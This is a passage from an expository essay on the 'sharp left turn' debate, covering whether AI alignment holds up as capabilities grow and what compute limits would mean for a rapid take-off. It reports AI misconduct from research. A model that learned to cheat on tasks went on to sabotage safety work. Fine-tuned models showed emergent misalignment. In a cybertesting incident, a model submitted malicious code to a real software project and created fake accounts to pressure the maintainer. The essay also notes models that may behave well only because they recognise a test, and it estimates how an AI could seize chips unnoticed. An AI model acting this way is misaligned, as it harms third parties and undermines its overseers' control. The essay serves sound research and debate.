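He expects either process to be less abrupt than the rise of culture, because neither would suddenly release a learner many orders of magnitude faster than any before it. He also thinks researchers can study both in advance, because early forms of both existed in 2023.

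Pope expects alignment to survive these changes too. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, including better rules for choosing a model's size and ways of spreading training over many small chips, and predicts that none of the advances would interfere catastrophically with any of the techniques. If a new design upset an alignment technique, he thinks ordinary engineering could usually repair it. His main exception is interpretability, which depends on the details of a model's internal structure. He has not tested these predictions by experiment, and he urges people to test the pairs. He considers AI systems that refine their own training data riskier, because models get their values mostly from data and repeated rounds of refinement could move those values away from human ones.

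### Generating, selecting and accumulating

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but says Pope discusses only the first of the three ingredients that Byrnes considers necessary for open-ended progress, the generation and sharing of ideas. Pope expects no jump because humans transmit far more ideas than other animals do, and language models resemble humans in this respect. Byrnes replies that an AI with this ingredient alone could keep up with human knowledge and add a little to it, but could also produce a great deal of nonsense without people to weed out its bad ideas.

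Selection is easy in some fields. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, could improve without new data because the rules always determined who had won. Proof assistants, which are programs that check formal proofs, can provide similar feedback in mathematics. Law, military strategy and business have no such checker, but humans built modern mathematics without one too. Byrnes credits this to discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and coherent, which works in any field and improves with practice. An AI with all three ingredients could go as far beyond its training data as today's knowledge is beyond that of ancient Egypt. Byrnes and Pope also disagree about how much such an AI would still depend on new experiments.

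In January 2025, Byrnes judged that public models didn't have all three ingredients together, and wrote that AI hadn't proved any long-standing conjecture by itself. AI has since settled several famous ones. The systems of late 2026 generate many ideas, and they come closest to having all three ingredients in formal mathematics. Models propose proofs, a proof assistant rejects the faulty ones, and the rest can go into a library for other models to build on. Programming with good tests is similar.

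The ingredients are less complete in other fields. Models can often tell a good legal or business argument from a bad one, but they have no reliable checker to correct their judgment, and what they work out mostly stays in notes and files. Their trained knowledge usually changes only when developers retrain them on data the developers have chosen, so people still control much of the accumulation. The ingredients have also arrived unevenly across fields, which fits Byrnes's guess that the transition would be more gradual than a single training run and might take a couple of years.

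### The story of Ev

Pope has a separate objection to the inference about goals. Each brain learns throughout its life from its own rewards and mistakes, and no living person's brain learned in the ancestral environment. Pope therefore calls ancient and modern humans different "training runs", like two robots that use the same learning program in different warehouses. People usually tell the story as if humans had trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one, like the robot that learned its job among red labels and then moved to another warehouse. Two robots trained in different warehouses would unsurprisingly behave differently, but that is little evidence of what a single trained robot will do when it moves.

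Byrnes offers a different analogy that avoids this problem. In it, an intelligent but not omniscient demigod called Ev sets out 100,000 years ago to design humans with high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of innate drives. For example, pain discourages injury, and a detector on the tongue rewards them for eating sugar when they are hungry. She tests groups of them in Africa, makes adjustments, and then leaves them alone until 2025.

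Ev stands for the programmers of a future AI. Learning within a human lifetime stands for the AI's training, and adults stand for the trained systems, which never quite stop learning. The 100,000 years stand for a period in which AI systems work things out and act without people understanding and approving every step.

When Ev returns, much of what people do surprises her. Some care intensely about the position of Jupiter in the sky. Others dislike the hunger she gave them and take Ozempic to reduce it. The drive she gave them to explore the local landscape now keeps them indoors playing video games, and hardly anyone would bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. The drives still work. In the environment where she tested them, they led to behaviour that was good for fitness, although nobody there had heard of fitness. But people have since used their intelligence to create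 options that she never tested.

The story also contains an answer to Pope's claim that culture was a one-time release. Byrnes is confident that Ev would be even more shocked if she skipped another 100,000 years, because humans are still generating, selecting and accumulating ideas. This is a good argument that the changes can continue for a very long time, but a weaker one that they come suddenly.

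One might object that Ev is rather stupid and could have foreseen many of these surprises. Byrnes hopes that AI developers will do better, though he expects some to be careless about the drives they install. Developers can also supervise their AIs during use, whereas Ev left her creations alone. Byrnes considers this a bigger difference than testing beforehand, and his final view of alignment depends heavily on how much of this supervision people can keep up.

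### Whether humans abandoned fitness

Soares's argument assumes that humans stopped serving what evolution selected them for, and several writers dispute this. Jacob Cannell argued in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that humans are a case of alignment success. Measured by number of gene copies, humans have scored more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. He accuses Soares of criticising one detail of the design while ignoring the score. He would also expect to find the remains of extinct earlier civilisations, such as one built by dinosaurs, if intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing. He admits a selection effect, since humans wouldn't be around to discuss the question if their own line had failed early.

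A commenter called TekhneMakre replied that natural selection doesn't favour large numbers as such. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours will spread to every member of the species, even if each copy slightly lowers the whole species' fertility and the species then goes extinct. Selection within a species favours genes that increase their relative frequency, and many people knowingly pass up chances to increase the frequency of theirs.

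The two continued in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue from October 2023. TekhneMakre pointed out that few men are keen to donate sperm, and that many couples who could raise children avoid conceiving any. Cannell answered that in many species most individuals never reproduce, and that a population can be well aligned even when nearly all its members are not. TekhneMakre eventually decided that it makes little sense to call humans misaligned with evolution, because evolution doesn't plan and has no goal to be misaligned with, but kept the narrower claim that a process selected very hard for one thing and produced minds that try to do another.

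Kaj Sotala also questions whether genetic fitness was evolution's target. The title of his 2023 essay describes fitness as a measure of selection strength, not as the thing selected. Peppered moths illustrate the distinction. Dark moths did better when soot blackened English trees, and pale ones did better when the air cleared. Fitness measured how strongly conditions favoured each colour, but selection produced moths of a certain colour, not moths that pursued fitness. In humans, it produced a set of drives. As Byrnes summarises Sotala's view, people still like sweet food and sex and act on these drives, so things are going much as Ev (evolution personified) intended.

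Katja Grace of AI Impacts goes further in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* (2024), suggesting that selection in the broadest sense favours whatever tends to exist, including rocks at the bottoms of mountains. Humans might do extremely well by that standard, since they could spread to other galaxies, although she also sees a large chance that they will wreck their prospects. One reader replied that surviving and colonising the galaxy would help with most goals, so it isn't surprising that humans want to do both. If developers wanted only an AI that tried to keep existing, they would have much less to worry about.

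These writers mostly agree that there are a great many humans, that they usually want some children, and that very few of them care about gene copies for their own sake. Whether this counts as success depends on the target, and a natural process may not have one. Byrnes makes the same point about Ev, who could have designed the same humans for many different reasons. AI developers do have intentions, so a system that met a reasonable but unintended reading of its training objective would do little to reassure them.

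Cannell's optimism also depends on how fast AI takes off. He compares humanity as a whole to a large population of AI systems, in which individual failures average out. If the first AI to pass some threshold quickly took over the world, he thinks a better comparison would be a single medieval person who did so by magic. He gives a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on fitness, and he considers the remaining risk of doom high.

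### What one case can support

Human history shows that a general learner can pull far ahead of every other species without evolving new genes for each skill, but it is poor evidence of how long a similar change would take in AI. If the human jump took 100,000 years, it spanned about 5,000 generations. If a generation corresponds to one adjustment by gradient descent, as the usual mapping suggests, the whole change could fit into part of one training run. If it corresponds to the release of a new model, the change would take more than a thousand years at four releases a year. The analogy doesn't show which mapping is right. The human jump also wasn't fast when measured in years, since people with brains much like ours spent most of that time without farming. A forecast of a sudden jump in AI therefore has to rest on facts about AI, such as how quickly AI systems can improve AI research.

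The inference about goals is stronger. One case is enough to show that strong selection for one result can produce capable minds that care about other things, but not how often this happens when the designer has foresight, chooses the rewards and can intervene during training. Soares's claim that alignment fails by default therefore depends on his argument about how training works.

The human case doesn't show a link between a species' goals and how fast its capabilities grow either. Apes didn't care about their genetic fitness any more than humans do, so the mismatch existed long before the jump in human capabilities, and contraception only made it easier to see. A species that wanted only more descendants could have used language and tools to take over the planet just as quickly.

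## What language models show about the generalisation of alignment

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge reversed Soares's claim, arguing that the ability to judge outcomes should carry over to new situations more easily than the ability to bring them about. A passing remark in a paper about training language models on human feedback prompted the essay. In this method, developers train a reward model to score answers roughly as people would, then train the main model to get high scores. The remark was a conjecture that reward models usually generalise better than the models they are used to train.

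Most of Millidge's reasons rest on the claim that judging is easier than doing. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, and notice when they aren't getting it, long before they are good at getting it. Reward models are often small components attached to a much larger model, and they work well without much training. A judge can also be cautious and treat any outcome it is unsure about as bad, whereas a system that has to act in an unpredictable world can't deal with uncertainty so simply. Millidge also points out that people love to discuss their values, so a model that learns to predict their writing picks up those values with little extra training. Millidge thought that language models already judged ethical questions about as well as people do.

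Byrnes, who is less optimistic, illustrates this view well in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. He doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. People can therefore give an AI preferences about things nobody can do yet.

Judging isn't always easier than acting. Showing that a program has no security holes can be harder than writing it, and working out whether a plan will do more good than harm may be as hard as carrying it out. Millidge also cited the poor performance of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, as evidence that acting is hard. Agents have improved a lot since 2024, so that evidence is weaker now.

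Soares could accept nearly all of Millidge's case, because he counts knowing the right answer as a capability. He expects a very capable AI to understand human values well and doubts only that it will act on them. Millidge admits that he does not fully understand how developers instil values in an agent. He also warns that a model trained hard against a weaker reward model may find answers that the reward model scores too highly.

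*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, explains why a model's knowledge might keep improving after training while its values don't. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that answers to problems with logarithms nearly always start with a 2. Eventually a program that relies on one of its answers will fail, perhaps by mispredicting how a bridge behaves in a storm, and the model can trace the mistake to the rule and stop trusting it. Now suppose that training meant to make the model nice has also given it a desire to make people dependent on it. The model may notice this desire, but no program crashes because of it, and whether the model tries to get rid of it depends on its other desires. A model could want to have the values its developers intended, but the developers would first have to instil that wish. The essay applies Yudkowsky's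 point about reality correcting beliefs to the time after training, when developers may no longer be scoring anything.

### How much the AI works out alone

Byrnes thinks the two sides disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of supervision. If people review and give feedback on each of an AI's discoveries, they can clarify their wishes as new options appear, and alignment can keep up. If the AI generates, selects and accumulates ideas by itself for a long time, its concepts and options change repeatedly, and its good motives have to survive every change without human feedback.

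Byrnes considers several replies an optimist might make. One is that people will stay involved at every step, as they mostly did when he wrote in January 2025. He doubts this will last, since anyone who wants AI to make researchers ten times as productive is asking for an AI that can work alone. Another is that an AI might use its inventiveness only on its assigned problem, such as designing a protein, and never on finding strange new ways to satisfy its own drives. He considers this neither safe by default nor hopeless, and would want to know how the AI was built before judging. A third is that developers could use interpretability tools to shape an AI's motives directly. He thinks this might work, but the motives would have to hold through unlimited rounds of new ideas with no later correction, and he leans towards pessimism.

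Byrnes also worries that obedience may not be enough. Governments fund some dangerous virus research because they want it done, so an AI that follows their preferences won't stop it. An AI that talked officials out of funding it would be acting on its own judgement, and the argument that AI can easily learn human preferences wouldn't show that this judgement was good.

If Byrnes is right, experiments on today's models test the optimists' case where it should be strongest, because most of these models work on short tasks or under fairly close supervision. If there were a sharp turn, such experiments would show a model's good behaviour failing in many fields at once when it becomes more capable. In a gradual drift, its conduct or aims would worsen a little with each stage of training. A model with ordinary patchy alignment behaves well in some situations and badly in others, with no clear relation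 to how capable it is.

### Bad lessons that spread

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on one narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, for example by giving harmful advice or deceiving people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and other groups have since found it too.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues measured the effect at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They fine-tuned a model (trained it a little further on a small set of examples) to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. As expected, its scores on two medical tests fell, by 0.35 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also did worse in areas unrelated to medicine. Its score fell by 0.36 on a general test of misalignment, by 0.46 on questions about its goals and preferences,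 and by 0.27 on compliance with OpenAI's rules of conduct.

One explanation, proposed by Marks and colleagues (2026), is that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, from the text it reads, and that later training selects and refines one of them. If so, training on bad advice would change the character as well as the advice. Wang and colleagues (2025) found patterns inside a model that correspond to a toxic character. Strengthening these patterns made the model misbehave across a wide range of tasks.

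Emergent misalignment is a little like a sharp left turn, because the failure spreads across many fields at once. But Soares's claim is about good training that stops working when a system becomes more capable. The fine-tuned models hadn't become more capable, and researchers had deliberately taught them to do something bad.

An experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) comes closer. They gave models information about ways to cheat, then trained them on tasks where cheating raised the score, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. At about the point in training when the models learned to cheat, they also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work. The new skill and the wider failure arrived together, but the wider misbehaviour lessened when the training instructions openly asked for cheating. The wording of the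 instructions shouldn't matter if the cause was purely a gain in ability, so the cause seems to have been what the cheating taught the models about how to behave.

These results also suggest that lessons about conduct can affect a model's behaviour outside the domain where it learned them. If a bad lesson in medicine can change how a model behaves everywhere, a good one might too.

### Good lessons that spread

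To test this, Jagadeesh and colleagues wrote realistic conversations in twelve fields, including law, education and engineering, that each called for one of fifteen good traits, such as truthfulness, fairness or openness to correction. In one, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before an important visit in 50 minutes, and a good answer avoids updating the whole fleet just for appearances. The researchers then trained two models by reinforcement learning with the same amount of computing. One received only ordinary training data. For the other, they replaced 5 per cent of the data with the new conversations and rewarded the good traits.

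The second model did better on 44 of 53 tests, most of which other people had built for other purposes. Across all 53, its scores were 9.1 percentage points higher on average. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on 3.

A stricter version used only conversations about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests, including ones for deception and for cheating on programming tasks. Some of the programming tasks can be passed only by cheating. The model's score for not cheating on them rose from 0.14 to 0.40, which is a large gain but still leaves a lot of cheating.

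The researchers tested other explanations for the gains. When they kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the gains disappeared, so the gains depended on what was rewarded and not only on the subject matter. The model refused more requests (24 per cent on the alignment tests, up from 13), but it also did better on questions that both models answered. They couldn't rule out that the model had become better at recognising tests. On questions taken from real use, where this should matter less, it still improved on 14 of 16 tests, though by only 3.6 points on average.

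Training on good traits also gave the model some protection against later harmful training. After the same fine-tuning on unsafe medical advice, it lost 0.08 on the general misalignment test, compared with 0.36 for the other model. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the other model hadn't been through reinforcement learning, and any long course of reinforcement learning might make a model's behaviour harder to change.

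This is the best experimental support for Millidge's side, since it concerns conduct as well as judgement. It does not reproduce Soares's scenario, because neither model became much more capable or spent months discovering things alone. The same study also gives evidence that alignment is patchy. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between pairs of alignment tests was only about 0.11, where 1 would mean that the tests ranked the models identically. The results were more closely related than chance would produce, but a model that does well on one test may easily do badly on another.

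### Lessons that fade

Other kinds of training have had much less effect. One is midtraining, an extra stage between a model's first training, on predicting text, and its later training on tasks. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that documents about misbehaving AIs made a model misbehave more, and suggested that documents about well-behaved AIs might help. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested this on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. One version trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, such as summaries of invented films. Another trained on the same number of documents about AIs that choose the wrong action, and a third skipped the stage. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

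On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the versions ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the version that had read about good AIs and the one that had read about bad AIs scored about the same on all but two tests, and the version that had read about bad AIs behaved better on one of those. When the three versions worked as agents, they were indistinguishable on average.

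The bad lesson faded along with the good one, so this looks like ordinary patchy generalisation rather than a problem specific to alignment. The midtraining was probably too weak to matter much in unfamiliar situations, and OpenAI notes that it tried only one collection of documents and that more might have worked. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that a different kind of midtraining did help. It used documents discussing the written rules for the model's own conduct, and ordinary alignment training followed. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values depending on which rules the documents covered, and the method substantially reduced misconduct by agents. Perhaps midtraining matters mainly as preparation for later alignment training, which OpenAI's experiment left out.

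OpenAI's three versions also improved on nearly all of the conversation tests as reinforcement learning went on, although nobody was training them to be safe. That is the opposite of gradual drift, but two of the versions' scores on the multiple-choice questions stayed level or fell slightly.

However, a model's aims may drift even as its scores rise. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that a truly aligned AI probably wouldn't always tell its graders what they want to hear, so training may favour a model that cares more about its score. Such a model would also tend to do well on alignment tests, so their results wouldn't easily distinguish it from a model that had become better aligned.

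### Fixes tested on larger models

Soares expects alignment methods that worked on weaker systems to fail on stronger ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested at Anthropic whether fixes found on a small model also work on a larger one (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, August 2026). For each of ten failures, including deception, flattery and the pursuit of power, five AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods and trying them on a small open model. Each attempt was limited to about half an hour on one chip, and the agents weren't allowed to copy good answers from a stronger model.

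The agents worked to improve three to five tests at once. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raised a test score from 0.6 to 0.8 closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall result was the geometric mean of these shares across all the tests, so a method scored zero overall if its score on any single test did not improve.

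For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held when another AI invented new scenarios and questioned the model over several turns. When the agents worked on only one test, however, the result didn't generalise.

In these experiments, alignment fixes survived a change of setting and a modest change of scale, with no sign of a sharp left turn. The strength of this evidence depends partly on how new the settings were, and the unseen test for power-seeking used other games from the same collection. The change in scale was a factor of 4.7, less than one order of magnitude. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the fixes would survive prolonged reinforcement learning on other tasks.

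A smaller trial came closer to the situation that worries Soares. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts used about 2,400 training examples and reached 65 per cent on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released model, which had the full training. It is encouraging that a weaker model could do this for a stronger one, but the gap between them was small, with scores of 156 and 158 on a general index of capability.

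Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time, and each attempt to find and fix one will then take much longer. They worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Capabilities could then get further ahead of alignment even without a sharp left turn.

### An attack on a real software project

The most serious failure in this period occurred during a test of hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI left internet access on, as was then its practice. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations unconnected to the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

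Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected, or about one in five. That leaves one affected run among the other 79. The model's usual safeguards against hacking were off for the test. Nobody was harmed, but in the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

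Mythos 5 might simply have thought that everyone it met was part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the situation in simulated copies of the test. The model often reasoned that its targets weren't real, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

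Mythos 5's judgement had generalised well enough for it to recognise the harm, as Millidge would predict, but it often attacked anyway. This is a problem for any argument that good judgement leads directly to good conduct.

This is weak evidence for a sharp left turn. The model was still pursuing the task its testers had set. It ignored limits that any reasonable person would have understood to apply, which is bad, but it didn't reveal a new aim. Most of its runs involved no such action, and Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less pronounced behaviour in other companies' models.

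AISI also found an uneven pattern when it looked more broadly at cheating in cybersecurity tests. Every model it examined tried to cheat some of the time, and more capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than others. AISI concluded that the details of a model's training mattered a good deal, as well as its raw ability. If greater ability steadily worsened behaviour, cheating should have tended to rise with ability. These results can't show whether behaviour would worsen past a threshold of ability that no model has reached.

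### What could count against the thesis

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares warned that encouraging results like those above would be weak evidence about what happens after the turn. He wrote this before any of these experiments, so his supporters didn't invent the argument to explain away the results. Byrnes similarly wrote, in a reply to a reader, that observing models from before the turn can't settle the argument, because the turn consists of a change those models haven't gone through.

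The warning is reasonable, but Millidge also expects good results, so good results can't be evidence for one side over the other. The failures are hardly more conclusive. Soares could cite Mythos 5 as an example of ability without restraint, but a critic could answer that it stayed within the test's limits in most of its runs.

A better test would measure how alignment changes as generalisation improves. *Does the Friendliness of Current LLMs Depend on Poor Generalization?*, a draft posted on a forum, asks whether current models are friendly partly because they generalise badly and have to learn each skill through long training. It suggests roughly measuring how well different models generalise, giving them the same alignment training, and comparing the results. If the training worked less well the better a model generalised, Soares's argument would gain support. If it worked equally well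 or better, the idea that general ability breaks trained habits would look weaker.

The evidence from OpenAI's own models is only suggestive. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that overall scores for good traits rose from o3 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5. But OpenAI changed its training between models, so the scores do not show what the same alignment training would have done to each one. Openness to correction, the trait Soares most expects to fail, also remained one of the weaker ones.

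The strongest reason for Soares's supporters to change their minds would come from an AI that had worked largely alone for months, in a field with no automatic checker, and had reached ideas and options well beyond anything in its training. Researchers would need to find that it still accepted correction and stayed within its limits when it could gain by doing otherwise. They would also need good evidence that it didn't know they were watching, which may be the hardest requirement to meet with current methods. AISI found, for example, that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously sabotaged safety research, but it couldn't rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test. Both sides would also have to agree beforehand on how much independent discovery was enough. Otherwise, Soares's supporters could say that a good result showed only that the turn was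 still to come.

Physical limits are not directly relevant to any of this, although a chip shortage might delay the next model and give researchers more time to study the current one.

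## The physical limits of computing hardware

Physical limits matter much more to the speed of AI progress. To become vastly more intelligent within days, an AI would need far more useful computation, which could come only from more chips, better chips or better programs. Yudkowsky and Jacob Cannell, who regards human evolution as a success for alignment, disagree about all three, and their dispute starts with the brain.

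In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky argued that engineers could build a mind as powerful as a human one that uses less computation than a brain does. One of his reasons was that biology is wasteful. Neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out before they can fire again, and he estimated that the brain is roughly half a million times less energy-efficient at computing than the thermodynamic limit allows. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), Cannell, who has worked on neuroscience and graphics chips, called this badly wrong. He thinks the brain is close to the best that hardware of its kind can do, so an AI redesigning itself would find little waste to remove.

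### The minimum energy of a computation

The relevant limit takes its name from the physicist Rolf Landauer. Erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, releases at least this much heat:

minimum energy per erased bit = *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At body temperature the minimum is about 0.02 electronvolts (eV), a tiny unit of energy that physicists use for single particles. Ordinary computers constantly erase bits. If a computer adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the 8, the original numbers can't be recovered, because 2 and 6 would have given the same result.

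Cannell assumes the brain runs on 10 watts and performs about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second, where each operation is one signal crossing a connection between two neurons.

10 watts ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10⁻¹³ joules per operation ≈ 600,000 eV

Cannell rounds Yudkowsky's claim to six orders of magnitude. An improvement of that size would reduce the energy used per synaptic operation to about 0.6 eV. That is still some 30 times Landauer's limit, so the limit alone doesn't rule out the improvement. Cannell therefore has to show that a synaptic operation must use far more energy than erasing one bit.

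Cannell argues that a useful operation must use much more than 0.02 eV, because it has to be reliable and precise. By his figures, a switch that uses only 0.02 eV fails 49 per cent of the time. At 0.1 eV it fails once in a hundred, and a reliable bit takes about 1 eV. A synapse also multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection. Cannell estimates that this takes about 6,000 eV with analogue signals at 8-bit precision. He adds that carrying signals along the wiring uses most of the energy.

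*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, argues in reply that the laws of physics require none of these energy losses. A machine can in principle recover most of the energy it uses to represent a bit, and has to lose only 0.02 eV when erasing it, however reliable the bit is. It can also multiply digitally, and erasing the 16 bits in two 8-bit numbers takes about 16 × 0.02 = 0.32 eV. Moving information requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

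The brain's distance from the limit therefore depends on what one counts as the minimum.

| Assumed minimum for one synaptic operation | Energy | The brain's use, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at Landauer's limit | 0.02 eV | about 30 million |
| Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally (DaemonicSigil) | 0.32 eV | about 2 million |
| One reliable bit (Cannell) | 1 eV | about 600,000 |
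| Multiplying with analogue signals at 8-bit precision (Cannell) | 6,000 eV | about 100 |

Cannell answered in the comments that he had meant conventional computers, which erase bits and lose the energy as heat. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle do better, but he said hardly anyone works on them and they may never be practical. He agreed to state this qualification more carefully. DaemonicSigil seems to be right about the physics. Cannell's forecast about engineering may well be correct for the next few years, but it is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could eventually build.

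A superintelligence could also use a brain the size of a factory, as a commenter called habryka pointed out under Cannell's first post. If an artificial mind needed a thousand times as much power as a human brain, or 10 kilowatts, a one-gigawatt data centre could still run 100,000 of them. Another commenter recalled a comparison with flight, in which birds may travel further per calorie than jets, but jets are faster and carry passengers.

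Energy efficiency affects how cheaply AI can grow, but it doesn't cap the intelligence of a large machine. An AI also can't make its existing chips more efficient in this sense by rewriting its own code. A sudden take-off depends more on how many chips an AI could quickly acquire and how much its programs could improve.

### A week with every chip in the world

Cannell estimated the first of these in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023). He assumes that an AI improves itself by designing a better learning program and then training a new model with it. Training takes computing power, so the world's stock of chips sets a minimum time for each round.

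One analysis uses the brain to estimate how much computation it takes to train human-level AI. The brain's 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second may be equivalent to up to 10¹⁶ operations on a chip, and 32 years of learning is about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. Chips are much slower at fetching data from memory than at arithmetic, so the analysis raises the range to between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶. It put the world's stock of high-end AI chips at under a million, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

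10⁶ chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 10²⁶ operations per day

Cannell's upper estimate is that training a human-level AI takes 10²⁶ operations, so an AI that seized every high-end chip on Earth could do about one such training run a day. He assumes that each further level of ability takes ten times as much computing as the last. The first level above human would then need 10²⁷ operations, more than the 6 × 10²⁶ that those chips could supply in a week. If human level takes only 10²⁴, he allows perhaps three levels in a week, although by these figures the AI would finish two and be about halfway through the third.

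Even this would require a lot to go right for the AI. It would need the money or hacking skill to get most of the world's chips. Cannell guessed that only a tenth were available to rent, and that renting them all would cost over $1 million an hour. The AI would also need a much better design than rival teams, and an efficient way to train one model on chips scattered across the planet. Without that training method, each round would take 10 to 100 times as long.

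The stock of chips has grown enormously since then. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports July 2026 figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. More than 60 very large data centres, some still under construction, had the capacity of about 12 million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 27 per cent of the world's AI computing. That implies a world total of about 44 million H100-equivalents. An H100 performs roughly the 10¹⁵ operations a second that Cannell assumed, so his calculation can be updated as follows.

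4.4 × 10⁷ chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ operations per day

At this rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 40 minutes. An AI that started from there could complete two further levels in three days, but the third would take nearly another month. Having 44 times as many chips adds fewer than two levels, because each requires ten times as much computation as the one before. Cannell's main point, that an explosion can't go very far on existing hardware alone, still holds. But his numbers no longer rule out a large change within a week, and nobody knows how much more capable one "level" would make an AI.

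The growth in chips also weakens his conditions. A tenth of today's chips could perform four times as many operations a day as he calculated for the whole world in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing, so a tenth is a plausible share for one of the largest. An AI working inside such a company wouldn't have to seize anything from outsiders, but the company would still have to let it use the chips or fail to notice that it was using them.

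This growth took years, and no AI could make chip factories multiply their output in a week. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice the stock that Cannell assumed for the whole world.

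Cannell's bound also covers only full training runs. A commenter called Mishka expected AI researchers to progress mainly by adjusting and combining existing models, with only occasional large training runs. Cannell thought large runs would stay important because models gain most of their lasting knowledge in them. Another commenter, who agreed with Mishka, expected a gain of two orders of magnitude, give or take one, over 6 to 12 months. That would be much slower than the explosion Cannell was criticising, and his calculation doesn't exclude it.

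### How much better the programs can get

Cannell agreed that any very rapid gain would have to come mostly from software. Yudkowsky thought there was plenty of room for software to improve. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain must complete quick tasks in about a hundred consecutive steps, and it compensates by doing many things at once. A chip can perform a billion steps in a row. Since a fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one but the reverse isn't always possible, Yudkowsky expected that some of the tasks that require the most computation in the brain would require little on a chip.

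Cannell replied that a modern chip has nearly 100 billion transistors, and that doing one thing at a time would leave almost all of them idle. Successful AI designs were highly parallel, like brains. Later models partly support each man's view, because they still run on parallel hardware but gain a lot from reasoning through many steps in sequence.

They also disagreed about AlphaZero, which Yudkowsky cited because it surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Cannell answered that it had used 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games than any person could in a lifetime. He also thought Go was too simple to make use of most of a human brain, whereas ever larger networks continue to be useful in the real world. A reader objected that AI had also beaten people at Dota 2, a video game much more complicated than Go.

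Cannell argued more broadly that most of the promising approaches to building intelligence have already been tried. Evolution selected among nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years, and human researchers arrived at a similar solution, neural networks. Programmers also tend to reach the limits of what a machine can do quickly, and no engineer will get a modern game engine to run on an Atari 2600 from the 1970s. Cannell thought AI software could improve by perhaps a few orders of magnitude, but that developers would need much of that improvement just to reach powerful AI.

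One reader asked why an AI couldn't surpass Einstein in the same way that Einstein surpassed the average person, since he did so without extra computing power. Cannell answered that fame exaggerates differences in ability, and that human ability seems to level off at the top. Another reader said that the argument proves too much, because if animals' brains are also efficient, then efficiency didn't stop humans from far surpassing other animals. Cannell answered, much as Pope does, that the human jump came from language and culture, and that a species can make that transition only once.

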